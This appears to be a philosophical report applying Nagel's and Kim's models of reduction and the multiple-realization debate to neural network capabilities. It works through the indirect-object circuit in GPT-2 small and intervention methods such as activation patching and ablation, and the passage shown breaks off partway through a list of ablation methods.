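# Functional reduction of AI capabilities: what realizes a capability in one network, and whether models can still be compared

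## Background: capabilities, network mechanisms and the problem of multiple realization

Functional reduction explains a higher-level property by the lower-level things that produce it. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed it for the relation between mind and brain. One defines a property by its causal role (its typical causes and effects), finds what fills that role in a given kind of system, and explains how it does so. Neural network researchers do something similar when they look for the part of a network that produces a capability, such as adding numbers. But a second network may have the same capability and produce it in another way. Philosophers call this the problem of multiple realization, and have argued about it in the case of brains since the 1960s.

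### What a capability is

A capability is something a model can reliably do, regardless of how it does it. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give a more exact definition: a model has the capability to do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they take no position on whether models are agents. Since the definition concerns what a model would do, a model that never receives a sum can still be able to add, much as a pianist on a train still has the ability to play.

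To test a capability, a tester has to choose a set of queries and a condition for success. This is easy for adding two positive two-digit numbers. Each query is a pair of numbers, and the model succeeds if its output matches their sum. There are only 8,100 such pairs, so the tester can try them all.

Reasoning is harder to test than addition. A tester could use logic puzzles, mathematical proofs, legal arguments or journey planning, and a model might do well on one and badly on another. Whoever picks the test partly decides what "reasoning" means. Harding and Sharadin borrow checks from psychology, such as whether different tests of the same ability agree with one another. They also give the example of a man who claims he can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If we test him only on vases from another dynasty, his score is relevant to the claim only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are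 alike. People can therefore disagree about whether two models share a broad capability before anyone has looked inside either model. Addition mostly avoids this problem, which makes it a good test case.

Harding and Sharadin allow a success condition to cover a model's internal states as well as its outputs. A tester could require, for example, that the model represent the two numbers in a certain way. That may be sensible for some purposes, but this report treats capabilities as behavioural. If "can add" included a particular mechanism, the definition would rule out in advance that two networks with different mechanisms can both add.

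### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. Training changes the weights little by little to improve the outputs, and the weights normally stay fixed afterward. Activations are the intermediate results of the calculation for one input, so they change with every prompt. A neuron is a unit that takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's results feed into the next.

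Most modern language models are transformers, an architecture that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes in its survey of research on network mechanisms. A transformer splits text into short pieces called tokens and keeps a running list of numbers for each position in the text. Every layer contains attention heads, which mainly carry information from one position to another, and a block of neurons that works on each position separately. Given "23 + 45 =", attention heads might bring information about both numbers to the position after the equals sign, where neurons could combine it. Each head or block adds its output to the running list, so researchers can ask what any one of them contributed.

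Training usually starts from random weights and presents the data in a random order. A number called the random seed fixes both. Two networks with the same architecture and training data but different seeds end up with different weights, yet they may still get the same score on every test of addition.

Nobody writes the method of addition into such a network, so researchers have to find out by experiment how a model does a task. As *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) puts it, "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown." *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that neurons, weights and attention heads often don't match any clear function. One neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, and one concept may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore also work with features, which are patterns of activation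 that correspond to a concept.

### Circuits and interventions

A circuit is a set of a network's components that together carry out a task. Barez and colleagues treat a circuit as part of a graph of the network's whole calculation, in which the nodes are components or features and the edges are the flow of information between them.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes addition in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. To work out which month comes six months after August, the model first adds in ordinary base ten (8 + 6 = 14) and then converts the sum into a month. The researchers isolated 28 neurons that contribute to the addition step. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) summarizes the finding that the model represents a number as a position on several circles at once, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The circle with period 10 encodes the last digit,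 so 14 and 24 share a point on it, and the circle with period 2 encodes whether the number is odd or even.

Observation alone cannot establish that a circuit produces a capability, since a component may carry information that the rest of the network does not use. Researchers therefore intervene by changing the activity of chosen components and observing the effect on the output. In a common type of intervention, activation patching, they might run the network on "23 + 45" and on "23 + 41", then repeat the first run with some activations copied from the second. If the answer shifts from 68 towards 64, the patched components carry information about the second number that the network uses.

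Interventions can test whether a circuit is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. It is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when all activations outside it are replaced with those from an altered input. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour. "The circuit for addition" usually refers to the main part of a mechanism that also involves other parts of the network.

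### Nagel's model of reduction

Finding a circuit ties a capability to a mechanism. Whether this reduces the capability to the mechanism depends on what reduction requires. For much of the twentieth century, the standard answer was that the laws of one science must follow from those of another. Millikan (1999) gives an everyday example in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when they mix it with something sour. Chemists identify baking soda with NaHCO₃, the sour taste with the presence of hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide. Given these identifications, the cooks' law follows from chemistry.

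Ernest Nagel worked out the general model of reduction in *The Structure of Science* (1961), using the behaviour of gases as an example. The Boyle–Charles law states that pV = kT, where p is the pressure of an ideal gas, V its volume, T its absolute temperature and k a constant for a given mass of gas. The kinetic theory treats the gas as a collection of tiny elastic molecules that obey Newton's mechanics. From this and a statistical assumption about how the molecules move, physicists can derive that pV = 2E/3, where E measures the molecules' kinetic energy. They cannot derive the gas law from these premises alone, because none of them mentions temperature. They also need the statement 2E/3 = kT, which links temperature to molecular energy.

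Nagel drew two formal conditions from the case. Assumptions must connect the terms of the reduced theory with those of the reducing theory (connectability), and the laws of the reduced theory must follow logically from the reducing theory together with these assumptions (derivability). Later philosophers called the connecting statements bridge laws. A bridge law must state more than that two properties happen to occur together, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* stresses, though philosophers dispute how much more. It also usually doesn't follow from the meanings of the words, since people can use a thermometer competently without having heard of molecules. Similarly, the meaning of "can add" doesn't involve neurons, so a bridge law from addition to a circuit would need evidence.

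Nagel also asked what makes a reduction valuable. He thought physicists would probably have cared little about the kinetic theory if it had yielded only the Boyle–Charles law. The reduction mattered because it showed that many separate laws of heat were connected, and because it led to new laws and to better versions of old ones for gases under less ideal conditions. This standard is demanding for neural networks, since a statement that pairs one capability with one circuit in one model looks more like an isolated gas law than like the kinetic theory.

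### Putnam's argument from the octopus

In the 1950s and 1960s, some philosophers held that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, much as water is H₂O. In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), Hilary Putnam used pain to spell out what this identity theory requires. Its defenders must specify a physical-chemical state that a brain is in when, and only when, its owner is in pain. Mammal, reptile and octopus brains must all be capable of that state, and no physically possible creature that cannot feel pain may have a brain in it. If life on other planets can feel pain, the laws of nature must ensure that it has the state too.

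Putnam allowed that evolution might have produced the same physical state for pain in every species that feels it, just as octopuses and mammals separately evolved nearly identical eyes from different kinds of cells. But the identity theory covers every psychological state, so it is false if even one, such as hunger, has one physical correlate in mammals and a different one in octopuses. Its defenders could still count "the first state or the second" as a single physical state, but Putnam thought this too ad hoc to take seriously.

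The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* presents the argument with two premises. The first is that some mental kinds can be realized by distinct physical kinds. The second is that a mental kind realized in this way cannot be identical to any one of those physical kinds. If both premises are true, some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind. The argument is valid, so critics have disputed its premises, and the first is largely an empirical matter. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, human memory depends on the hippocampus, while bee memory depends on structures called mushroom bodies. Water, by contrast, does not appear to be multiply realized, since it has always turned out to be H₂O.

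Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state. He modelled an organism as a machine with a table that gives, for each internal state and each input, the probabilities of the next state and of the outputs. Whether a state is pain depends on its place in this table, which does not specify what the state consists of. He argued that similar behaviour in two systems is some reason to suspect similar functional organization, but a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details.

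### Fodor's case against reduction

Putnam had used multiple realization to argue against identifying mental states with brain states. In *Special Sciences* (1974), Jerry Fodor used it to argue against reduction, and extended the argument from psychology to economics and the other sciences above physics. He started from a strict version of the derivation model. On this version, reducing a special-science law that S₁ situations bring about S₂ situations requires a physical law that P₁ situations bring about P₂ situations. It also requires bridge laws stating that a situation is S₁ if and only if it is P₁, and S₂ if and only if it is P₂. Each kind in the special science then has a matching kind in physics.

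Fodor thought such matches very unlikely. His example was Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good. If the law is true, it applies to monetary exchanges, whether people make them with wampum, dollar bills or cheques. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description that covered them all would be "wildly disjunctive", an open-ended list of alternatives joined by "or". It would also have to cover every kind of money that people could use, since laws hold for possible cases as well as actual ones.

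Fodor rejected the long disjunction as a bridge law because joining laws with "or" does not in general produce a law. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and a law that friction causes heat, but it does not seem to be a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrates or heat. He held that laws need natural kinds, and that a disjunction of unrelated conditions is not one. He admitted that this explains "law" and "natural kind" in terms of each other, and that he had no way out of the circle. Anyone who finds the disjunction harmless will probably object to this circularity.

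He drew the same conclusion for psychology. The nervous systems of higher organisms may achieve the same psychological end by many neurological means, and there may be automata that fit psychological descriptions but have no neurons. If so, the classical picture of a unified science was "at the mercy of progress in the field of computer simulation". Whether the kinds match is an empirical question, and he expected that they do not but did not claim to have proved it.

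Fodor still accepted that every mental event is a physical event, a view he called token physicalism. Tokens are individual instances of a type, so the string "1 1 2" contains three tokens but only two types of numeral. He claimed that each token of a mental type can be physical even if the type doesn't match any physical type. He also suggested that philosophers had mistaken the aim of reduction, which he thought was mainly to explain the physical mechanisms by which events obey the laws of a special science. Such explanations can succeed even if the mechanisms differ from case to case.

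Some philosophers think Fodor's requirements for reduction were too strict. Nagel had noted that a bridge law may run only from the physical condition to the higher-level one, and Robert Richardson argued in 1979 that Nagel's model needs only these one-way links. Many different physical conditions could then each suffice for the same mental state. This may still allow laws to be derived, but it leaves open what the mental state is.

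### Two networks that can add

The textbook example of multiple realization is a program that runs on different kinds of hardware. A neural network can also run on different chips, but Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and weights, so changing the chip doesn't change the model. The harder case is when models with different weights have the same capability.

Suppose that two networks get all 8,100 two-digit sums right. One places numbers on circles, as Llama-3.1-8B does. The other uses many rules of thumb, each of which works for some range of numbers. Such a difference is plausible. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that researchers have been divided over whether language models add by an algorithm or by a "bag of heuristics". *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that models trained from scratch to add can develop different internal representations depending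 on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

Token physicalism holds for both networks, since each sum that either one completes is a series of operations on weights and activations, which researchers can record and repeat. It is harder to say what the ability to add is as a type. If it is the circle mechanism, then the second network cannot add, although it never makes a mistake. If it is "circles or rules of thumb", it is a disjunction of the kind Fodor described, and the next training run may add another mechanism to the list. If it is only the match between sums and answers, both networks have it, but this definition leaves out everything that explains how they get the answers.

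Putnam's functional states do not obviously help either. Two ways of adding are two different functional organizations, whatever hardware they run on, and Putnam later argued that systems in different computational states can share a mental state. Kim responded to this kind of problem by allowing each type of system its own identification instead of looking for one that covers them all. For the two networks, that would give a separate account of how each one adds, but leave open what, if anything, "the ability to add" refers to in both.

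## Kim's model: role, realizer, explanation

### Identities that hold in one domain

Putnam assumed that if pain is a brain state, it must be the same brain state in every creature that can feel pain. David Lewis rejected this assumption in 1969, in a review of the book that contained Putnam's paper. He compared pain to the winning number in a lottery, which changes from week to week. "The winning number" refers to whichever number wins a given draw, so we have to know which draw a speaker means. In the same way, Lewis thought, pain could be one state in humans and another in molluscs, and could even differ between Putnam and himself.

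Claims that identify a mental state with a physical state are relative to a domain. If "pain is brain state X" is short for "pain in humans is brain state X", an octopus that is in pain but not in state X is not a counterexample. In *Marrying the Merits of Nagelian Reduction and Functional Reduction*, Esfeld, Sachse and Soom (2011) credit Lewis and Kim with the resulting idea of local reduction, in which each group of systems gets its own reduction. Kim first restricted Nagel's bridge laws to such groups and later replaced them with definitions.

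### Bridge laws for one structure type

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted for the sake of argument that mental states have different realizers in different species. He concluded that the correlation between mental and physical states has to be restricted, not that there isn't one. Any system with a mental state belongs to some structure type, a class of systems alike enough to share the same physical basis for that state. If S is the structure type, M the mental property and P the physical property, the bridge law has this form:

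S → (M ↔ P)

A system of type S has M if and only if it has P. The law applies only to systems of type S. A structure type can be as broad as a species or as narrow as one organism, though Kim granted that a species may be too broad. He also tied structure types to a time, because an organism's structure can change.

Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer responded to multiple realization with one-way links, which require only that a physical state P be sufficient for a mental state M. Kim objected that this is too weak within a single system. Engineers who want to build a device with a certain psychology have to control when each mental state is absent as well as when it is present, so they need a physical condition that is both necessary and sufficient for it in that device. If the device has two mechanisms for the same state, the condition is that at least one of them is active.

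These restricted laws allow a local version of Nagel's derivation. One of Kim's examples of a possible psychological law is that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. Suppose that in humans pain occurs exactly when neural state N does, and anxiety exactly when neural state A does. These are the bridge laws human → (pain ↔ N) and human → (anxiety ↔ A). If neuroscientists find that N at random intervals causes A, the psychological law follows for humans. A theory is locally reduced for systems of type S when all its laws, restricted to those systems, follow from the lower-level theory and such bridge laws. If the same psychology is true of humans, reptiles and Martians, it has three local reductions, and each of its laws has three physical explanations.

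A local reduction needs Fodor's one-to-one match between kinds only within each structure type, so it can succeed even if the list of realizers is endless. Kim thought Fodor already accepted this much, since Fodor allowed that physical mechanisms explain psychological laws case by case. In Kim's view, Fodor withheld the word "reduction" because he had Nagel's uniform reduction in mind.

### What bridge laws leave unexplained

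By the late 1990s Kim had come to think that bridge laws, even in restricted form, were inadequate for reduction. In *Making Sense of Emergence*, Kim (1999) approached reduction through the emergentists, early twentieth-century philosophers such as Samuel Alexander and C. D. Broad, who held that nobody can predict or explain some properties of complex wholes from their parts. An emergentist can accept that pain always accompanies a certain brain state and still ask why that state comes with pain rather than an itch, and why it comes with any feeling at all. Nagel's model cannot explain this correlation because it uses the correlation as a premise.

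Nagel's conditions are also compatible with theories that no reductionist would accept. According to the doctrine of preestablished harmony, mind and body run in parallel without affecting each other. If this were true, many laws would correlate mental with physical states, and psychology could be reducible in Nagel's sense even though minds were not physical. Kim concluded that the long debate over whether such laws exist had largely missed the point.

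Kim also distinguished two kinds of prediction. If a property has always appeared in systems with a certain structure, we can predict inductively that it will appear in the next one. A theoretical prediction uses only knowledge of the lower level, so it can also cover structures nobody has seen before. For example, researchers might predict inductively that a network can add because earlier networks with a similar circuit could. To make a theoretical prediction, they would have to work out from an unfamiliar network's weights that it will output correct sums, which is much harder. Kim wanted a reduction to make theoretical predictions possible in principle.

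### The three steps

Kim's alternative was functional reduction, which he developed in works from 1998 to 2005. His standard example, which he admitted was simplified, is the reduction of the gene to DNA.

**Define the property by its causal role.** Biologists talked about genes for decades before they knew what genes were made of. They thought of a gene as whatever passes on traits from parents to offspring. On Kim's account, to be a gene is to be a mechanism that performs this task. The general form of such a definition is:

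To have E is to have some property P in the reduction base such that (i) C₁, …, Cₙ cause P to occur, and (ii) P causes F₁, …, Fₘ to occur.

E is the property to be reduced, and the reduction base is the set of lower-level properties. The causes in (i) and the effects in (ii) make up the causal role, although one list may be empty. Any P that meets the conditions is a realizer of E. The definition doesn't name a particular P, so it allows several realizers.

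Someone has to decide which causes and effects belong in the definition. Most of what biologists know about what genes do could count either as part of what "gene" means or as a discovery about genes. Kim allowed that empirical knowledge and theoretical aims can guide this decision, and that the boundary between meaning and discovery is vague and can shift. The decision matters because a more detailed role will usually have fewer realizers.

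It took years of laboratory research to establish that DNA plays the role of genes in organisms on Earth. Kim (2000), in *L'émergence, les modèles de réduction et le mental*, thought that philosophers had nothing to contribute to this search for a realizer. He expected scientists to proceed case by case, since they rarely look for every possible realizer of a property and usually want to know about the species they are studying. Other molecules could play the same role in other organisms, and DNA might not play it if the laws of nature were different.

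Kim's model also requires an explanation of how the realizer fills the role. In the case of DNA, each strand can serve as a template for a new partner, which is how a cell copies the molecule and passes it on. Cells also use the DNA sequence to build proteins, which affect the organism's traits. Kim expected finding the realizer and explaining how it fills the role to be parts of the same research, since it is hard to recognize a realizer without some theory of how it works.

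Endicott (2023), in *Functional Reduction with a Third Step*, dates this last step to Kim's 2005 book, although the 1999 paper already includes it. He argues that the step is essential because, without it, someone could claim it is a brute fact that DNA transmits traits, which no physicalist should accept.

Endicott also argues that the explanation must describe the system's parts. For example, water expands when it freezes because hydrogen bonds hold its molecules in a more open arrangement. He also imagines a machine that moves robotic arms. If we were told only that it contains a second machine that moves them, which contains a third, and so on, we would still not know how the arms move. Similarly, saying that a network can add because it contains an adding circuit explains little until we know what the circuit's components do with the numbers.

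### A definition in place of a bridge law

Kim (2006), in *Emergence*, compares the two models by deriving the statement that someone is in pain. A derivation on Nagel's model looks like this (C-fibres are nerve fibres that philosophers use as a stock example of what realizes pain):

1. Jones's C-fibres are active.
2. Anyone whose C-fibres are active is in pain.
3. Therefore, Jones is in pain.

A derivation on the functional model is longer:

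1. Jones is in neural state N.
2. In systems like Jones, tissue damage causes N, and N causes aversive behaviour.
3. By definition, to be in pain is to be in some state that tissue damage causes and that causes aversive behaviour.
4. Therefore, Jones is in pain.

Both derivations use a law. In the Nagelian one, the law connects the nervous system with pain, the connection the emergentists wanted to understand. In the functional one, the law connects N with tissue damage and behaviour. The word "pain" enters only with the definition, which doesn't count as an extra premise. Kim concluded that facts and laws about the lower level are enough to derive that Jones is in pain.

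On this view, the concept of pain is tied to behaviour and has no direct link to the brain. We discover empirically that a particular neural state produces this behaviour in humans. We can therefore understand the word "pain" without knowing which neural state realizes it.

The model works only for properties we can define by a causal role. Kim thought beliefs and desires probably qualify but the felt quality of pain does not, so his pain example shows only what a reduction would look like if pain could be defined this way. Capabilities, at least narrow ones, are easier to define. For example, a test for addition already specifies the inputs and the correct outputs.

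### The Causal Inheritance Principle

Suppose a stretch of DNA in a pea plant plays the role of a gene for purple flowers. We could ask whether the gene and the DNA are one thing or two. Kim's answer relies on his Causal Inheritance Principle. If a system has a functional property because it has a certain realizer, then that instance of the property has exactly the same causal powers as that instance of the realizer. The gene in this pea plant therefore has only the causal powers of the DNA, and it has all of them.

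Kim defended the principle by arguing that if it were false, the gene would have causal powers that nothing about the DNA could account for. He thought no serious physicalist could accept this.

Someone could accept the principle and still argue that the plant has two properties, each with its own instance, because having some mechanism that transmits traits is not the same as having DNA. Kim replied that the two instances would have identical causal powers, so we could never detect a difference between them. He presented this as a strong reason to treat them as one instance, though not a proof.

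The argument concerns single instances, and it is easy to read more into it. There are three identity claims that we could make about genes:

- **Identity of instances.** This plant's having the gene is the same thing as its having this DNA. The Causal Inheritance Principle supports this claim, which can be true even if the next organism uses a different molecule.
- **Identity within a structure type.** In organisms of type S, to be a gene is to be a certain kind of DNA sequence. This requires all organisms of type S to share a realizer. Only research on those organisms can establish that.
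- **Identity of the general property.** To be a gene is to be DNA, wherever there are genes. A single organism with another kind of gene would make this false. One could still identify the general property with a disjunction of all its realizers, but Kim preferred to keep only the general concept, which critics see as eliminating the property.

Kim tried to draw a conclusion about kinds from his claims about instances. He argued that science sorts things into kinds by their causal powers, and that instances with different realizers have different causal powers, so they must belong to different kinds. *Emergence Unscathed* (1993) objects that this step is ambiguous. Some causal kinds may include only instances with the same physical realizer, but Kim needs this to be true of every causal kind, and it is not. An iron bar and a bag of sand differ in many causal powers, yet if each has a mass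 of one kilogram, they will balance the same weight on a scale. It is reasonable to group them together when we care about mass and to separate them when we care about magnetism. We can therefore accept everything Kim claimed about instances and still group systems with different realizers together.

### Is the property the role or the realizer?

People who agree on all the biology can still disagree about what "being a gene" refers to. It could refer to the role, the property of having some mechanism that passes on traits. Philosophers call this a second-order property because its definition refers to other properties without naming a particular one. An organism from another planet could have this property without having DNA. Or "being a gene" could refer to the realizer, which is DNA in organisms on Earth. The alien organism would then have a different property that fits the same description.

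David (1997), in *Kim's Functionalism*, calls the view that a mental state is the role property "hard-core functionalism". He contrasts it with Kim's view, on which only the concept of pain is functional. For Kim, human pain, dog pain and Martian pain are each identical to some physical state, so human pain does not have multiple realizations. Only the general concept of pain applies to several different states. David points out that this brings Kim close to the old identity theory that functionalism was supposed to replace.

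Endicott counts it as reduction whether we identify a gene with its functional role or with the DNA that realizes that role. The first view reduces a biological property to a functional one that remains distinct from DNA, while the second also reduces it to something physical. Kim's definitions are worded in terms of roles, but he held that the property of having property Q is simply Q, so he identifies the reduced property with its realizer.

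If two networks add by different methods, they share one ability on the role view, but each has a different ability on the realizer view. Researchers who hold different views could give the same explanation of how each network adds, but they would disagree about whether comparing the networks' scores measures one property or two.

### Does the model still need bridge laws?

Critics have argued that Kim's model still relies on bridge laws to find the realizer. Esfeld and colleagues agree, citing Marras and Fazekas in support and Morris for the opposing view.

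Kistler (2000), in *Réduction fonctionnelle et réduction logique*, presents the problem as a failed derivation. Suppose we know that an organism has neural property F, and that an organism is by definition in pain if it has some property that fills a certain causal role. We can't conclude that the organism is in pain until we discover by experiment that F fills that role. Kistler argues that this discovery amounts to a local bridge law, S → (M ↔ P), under which anything with structure S has mental property M if and only if it has physical property P. If so, functional reduction is just Nagel's reduction carried out for one structure type at a time.

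Kim's later derivation suggests a reply. Its second line supplies the missing information: tissue damage causes N, and N causes aversive behaviour. Kistler is right that this information is empirical and that the definition can't replace it. But the second line doesn't mention pain, so it isn't a bridge law. Together with the definition, it implies that any system of this type in state N is in pain. To get the two-way law, we would also have to know that nothing else in such systems fills the role. On this reading, bridge laws are results of a functional reduction, not premises.

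The version in Esfeld and colleagues is harder to answer. Classical genetics describes the effects of genes in its own terms, such as the colour of a blossom, while molecular biology describes the effects of DNA in terms of proteins and other molecules. To recognize DNA as the realizer, biologists have to identify some of these molecular effects with the colour of the blossom, which requires a link between the two vocabularies. Kim's definitions are supposed to avoid this problem by describing the role in lower-level terms from the outset, but writing such a definition requires translating "blossom colour" into molecular terms, which depends on the same link.

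This hardly matters for addition. The definition refers to output tokens, and a language model's calculation ends with a score for each possible token, so the effects in the definition are already effects of the calculation. It matters more for reasoning, because nobody knows how to define a good argument in terms of tokens and activations.

Esfeld and colleagues also point out that a one-way link, from a realizer to the property, is enough to explain each instance of the property but not to derive the laws of the higher-level theory. Deriving those laws requires two-way links, at least within a structure type, as in Kim's 1992 account. Finding a circuit that adds therefore explains why a particular network gets its sums right, but it doesn't yet provide general laws about adding.

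### Objections from physics

Other critics have tested Kim's model on physical properties, such as the mass of a composite object. Kim had proposed that if a property is reducible to a lower level, facts about that level must be enough to predict and explain when it occurs. The emergentists thought that mass clearly passes this test, since we can calculate the mass of a table by adding the masses of its top and its frame. In a footnote, Kim doubted they were right, because physicists now regard the additivity of mass as an empirical matter, not a truth of arithmetic.

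Kistler used this point against Kim. When parts bind together, the whole has slightly less mass than the sum of the parts' separate masses, and the difference corresponds to the binding energy. In a table the difference is far too small to notice, but a helium nucleus has almost one per cent less mass than its two protons and two neutrons have separately. To calculate the mass of the whole, we therefore need an empirical law about the effects of binding. If a reduction could use only logic, mathematics and facts about the parts, the mass of a table would be irreducible. Kistler concluded that this standard must be wrong, because hardly any property is more obviously reducible than mass.

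Kistler was right to reject a standard that strict, but Kim probably didn't hold it. Kim explicitly allowed laws about lower-level processes among the premises and excluded only laws that connect the lower level with the property being reduced. The dispute is then about which kind of law we need for mass. Kistler regards it as a bridge law because it relates the masses of the parts to the mass of the whole. A defender of Kim could answer that the relation between mass and energy is a general law of physics that also applies to the parts. In either case, the objection is to Kim's standard for a successful reduction and doesn't show that any of the three steps fails.

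Rueger (2006), in *Functional reduction and emergence in the physical sciences*, argued that Kim's model fails for a class of physical properties at different spatial scales, and proposed a non-reductive account of how large-scale and small-scale properties are related. Kistler (2006), who had also criticized Kim, replied in *Reduction and emergence in the physical sciences* that Rueger had confused two meanings of "reduction". Within one level, a more detailed account reduces to a less detailed one, while between levels, a less detailed theory reduces to a more detailed one. Kistler added that it makes no sense to attribute a large-scale property such as thermal conductivity to things at the atomic level. Similarly, no single neuron in a neural network can add, so a reduction of addition has to show how neurons that cannot add produce correct sums together.

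## Reducing one capability in one network, step by step

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so it is tiny by current standards and easy to experiment on. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it usually rates "Mary" as a more likely next word than "John". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified a circuit in the model that performs the task. Other researchers have since re-examined that circuit many times, so it is a good case for trying Kim's three steps.

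### Step one: writing the capability as a role

Kim's first step is to define the property by its causes and effects. For a capability, the causes are inputs and the effects are outputs. According to Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, a task consists of a collection of prompts, a rule that fixes the correct answer to each prompt, and a measure of success. If we add a threshold, we can write the capability in Kim's form:

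Being able to identify indirect objects means having some mechanism P that (i) operates in response to sentences of a certain kind and (ii) causes the network to prefer the indirect object's name in at least 95% of those sentences.

Someone has to decide which sentences the role covers. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates and filled them with random first names, places and objects, each one token long. They used both orders of the two names, so a model that always repeated the first name would often fail. In every sentence, only the giver's name appears twice. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one about the gift, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With a threshold of 95%, the model therefore has the capability if the role covers only the original templates, but not if it covers only the longer passages.

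The success rate depends just as much on how we measure success. A language model gives every token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues compared only the two names. Over 100,000 sentences, the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time, by an average of 3.56. But its average probability was only 49%, because the model also gives some probability to other words. If we drew the next word at random from these probabilities, GPT-2 small would produce the right name only about half the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the model's accuracy on the task as 79.7%. The gap between this and 99.3% probably reflects a stricter measure of success, though the choice of sentences could also contribute.

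The threshold is partly a matter of convention too. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds for reasoning problems. A model can reliably solve a problem if its probability of success is above a chosen value δ, and the problem is out of reach if that probability is below a tiny value ε. Nothing in the network determines δ. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the threshold should depend on the capability, since a single instance of hate speech may be enough to worry a developer.

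A capability can also be defined by what is inside the model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes both this approach and a behavioral one, in which a model has a capability if it behaves like a given function over a stated set of inputs. Under the internal definition, a model can add if it contains any circuit that can add, even if that circuit is never active. This is useful for people who worry about hidden abilities, but it doesn't suit a functional reduction. If "can identify indirect objects" meant "contains a circuit of a certain kind", finding the circuit would show that the model has the capability but explain nothing more about it. The definition above therefore leaves out internal connections.

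### When success counts as a capability

A model can also meet a success condition by accident. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34. The model's answer is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model can add. They conclude that an account of capabilities has to rule out coincidences. It also has to require reliability, since a program that picks every token at random will occasionally answer correctly.

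A third requirement is to separate competence from performance. A model that can do a task may fail because of the wording of the prompt, just as a person who can spot forged vases may fail in a badly lit room. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts this distinction along with Harding and Sharadin's definition.

To meet all three requirements, Harding and Sharadin spell out what it means for a model to succeed if it "tried". A model can do X if, under some background conditions, such as a prompt format and a way of choosing output tokens, it reliably succeeds at X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. They propose a behavioural test for whether an output is directed at X. The output should change when testers change something relevant to the task and stay the same when they change something irrelevant. In the indirect-object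 task, replacing "John gave" with "Mary gave" should change the answer to "John", while replacing "store" with "park" should make no difference. Testers set aside the outputs that fail this test and measure the success rate on the rest.

The test cannot distinguish two capabilities that lead to the same behaviour in all conditions. Harding and Sharadin accept that testers may sometimes have to look inside the model to find the best explanation of an output. This gives the mechanism a limited role in the definition. Examining it can show that a model's success was a coincidence, but the definition doesn't require any particular method. Harding and Sharadin think, for example, that someone who detects forged vases with a rule of thumb has the ability, provided the rule gives the right answer for every vase.

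### Why "reasoning" is harder to write as a role

A definition of reasoning in the same form would be circular. It would say that to be able to reason is to have some mechanism that operates on problems that require reasoning and causes well-reasoned answers, so the word we want to define would appear in both the causes and the effects. For indirect objects, we can remove the circularity by listing templates and giving a rule for the right answer. Nobody has a comparable list or rule for reasoning as a whole.

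Harding and Sharadin argue that some capabilities may never have a good fixed benchmark. Their examples include making mathematical discoveries, where people may not know in advance what a correct answer looks like, and writing beautiful poetry. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) add that even ordinary task names cover an open-ended range of behaviour that researchers have described only partially and vaguely.

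Harding and Sharadin recount an experiment on the language model BERT, which scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. Researchers found that simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shares enough words with the premises, could explain much of its success. When they wrote examples for which these rules give the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell. They could write such examples because they knew, independently of the test, what it means for a conclusion to follow. With "reasoning" in general, though, people may disagree about whether a failed example is evidence against the capability or just a different task.

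Kim's model applies only to properties with a stated role. Researchers look for a realizer by changing parts of a network and measuring the effect on a behaviour, so they need a stated role to know which behaviour to measure. Reasoning could still be real and reducible, but someone has to define it first or replace it with narrower capabilities that people can define. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* takes the second approach and looks at how likely the model is to solve each problem, which works when people can check the answers. Even if researchers reduced every one of these narrower capabilities, they would still have to argue that together they amount to reasoning.

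### Step two: interventions for finding the realizer

The second step is to find the mechanism. The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution and shows how the network performs without it. But a head always outputs something, so researchers have to choose what to put in its place:

- **Zero ablation** sets the head's output to zero. Later components may depend on its usual average output, however, and Wang and colleagues found that this method gave noisy results.
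- **Mean ablation** uses the head's average output over a set of reference sentences. Wang and colleagues took the average over sentences with three different names, such as one in which Mary and John go to the store and Anna gives someone a drink. This preserves the grammar but removes the information that one name occurs twice.
- **Resampling** uses the head's output on another sentence, so later components receive a realistic value with the wrong information.
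- **Optimal ablation** uses constants that an algorithm has adjusted to keep the output as close as possible to the full model's.

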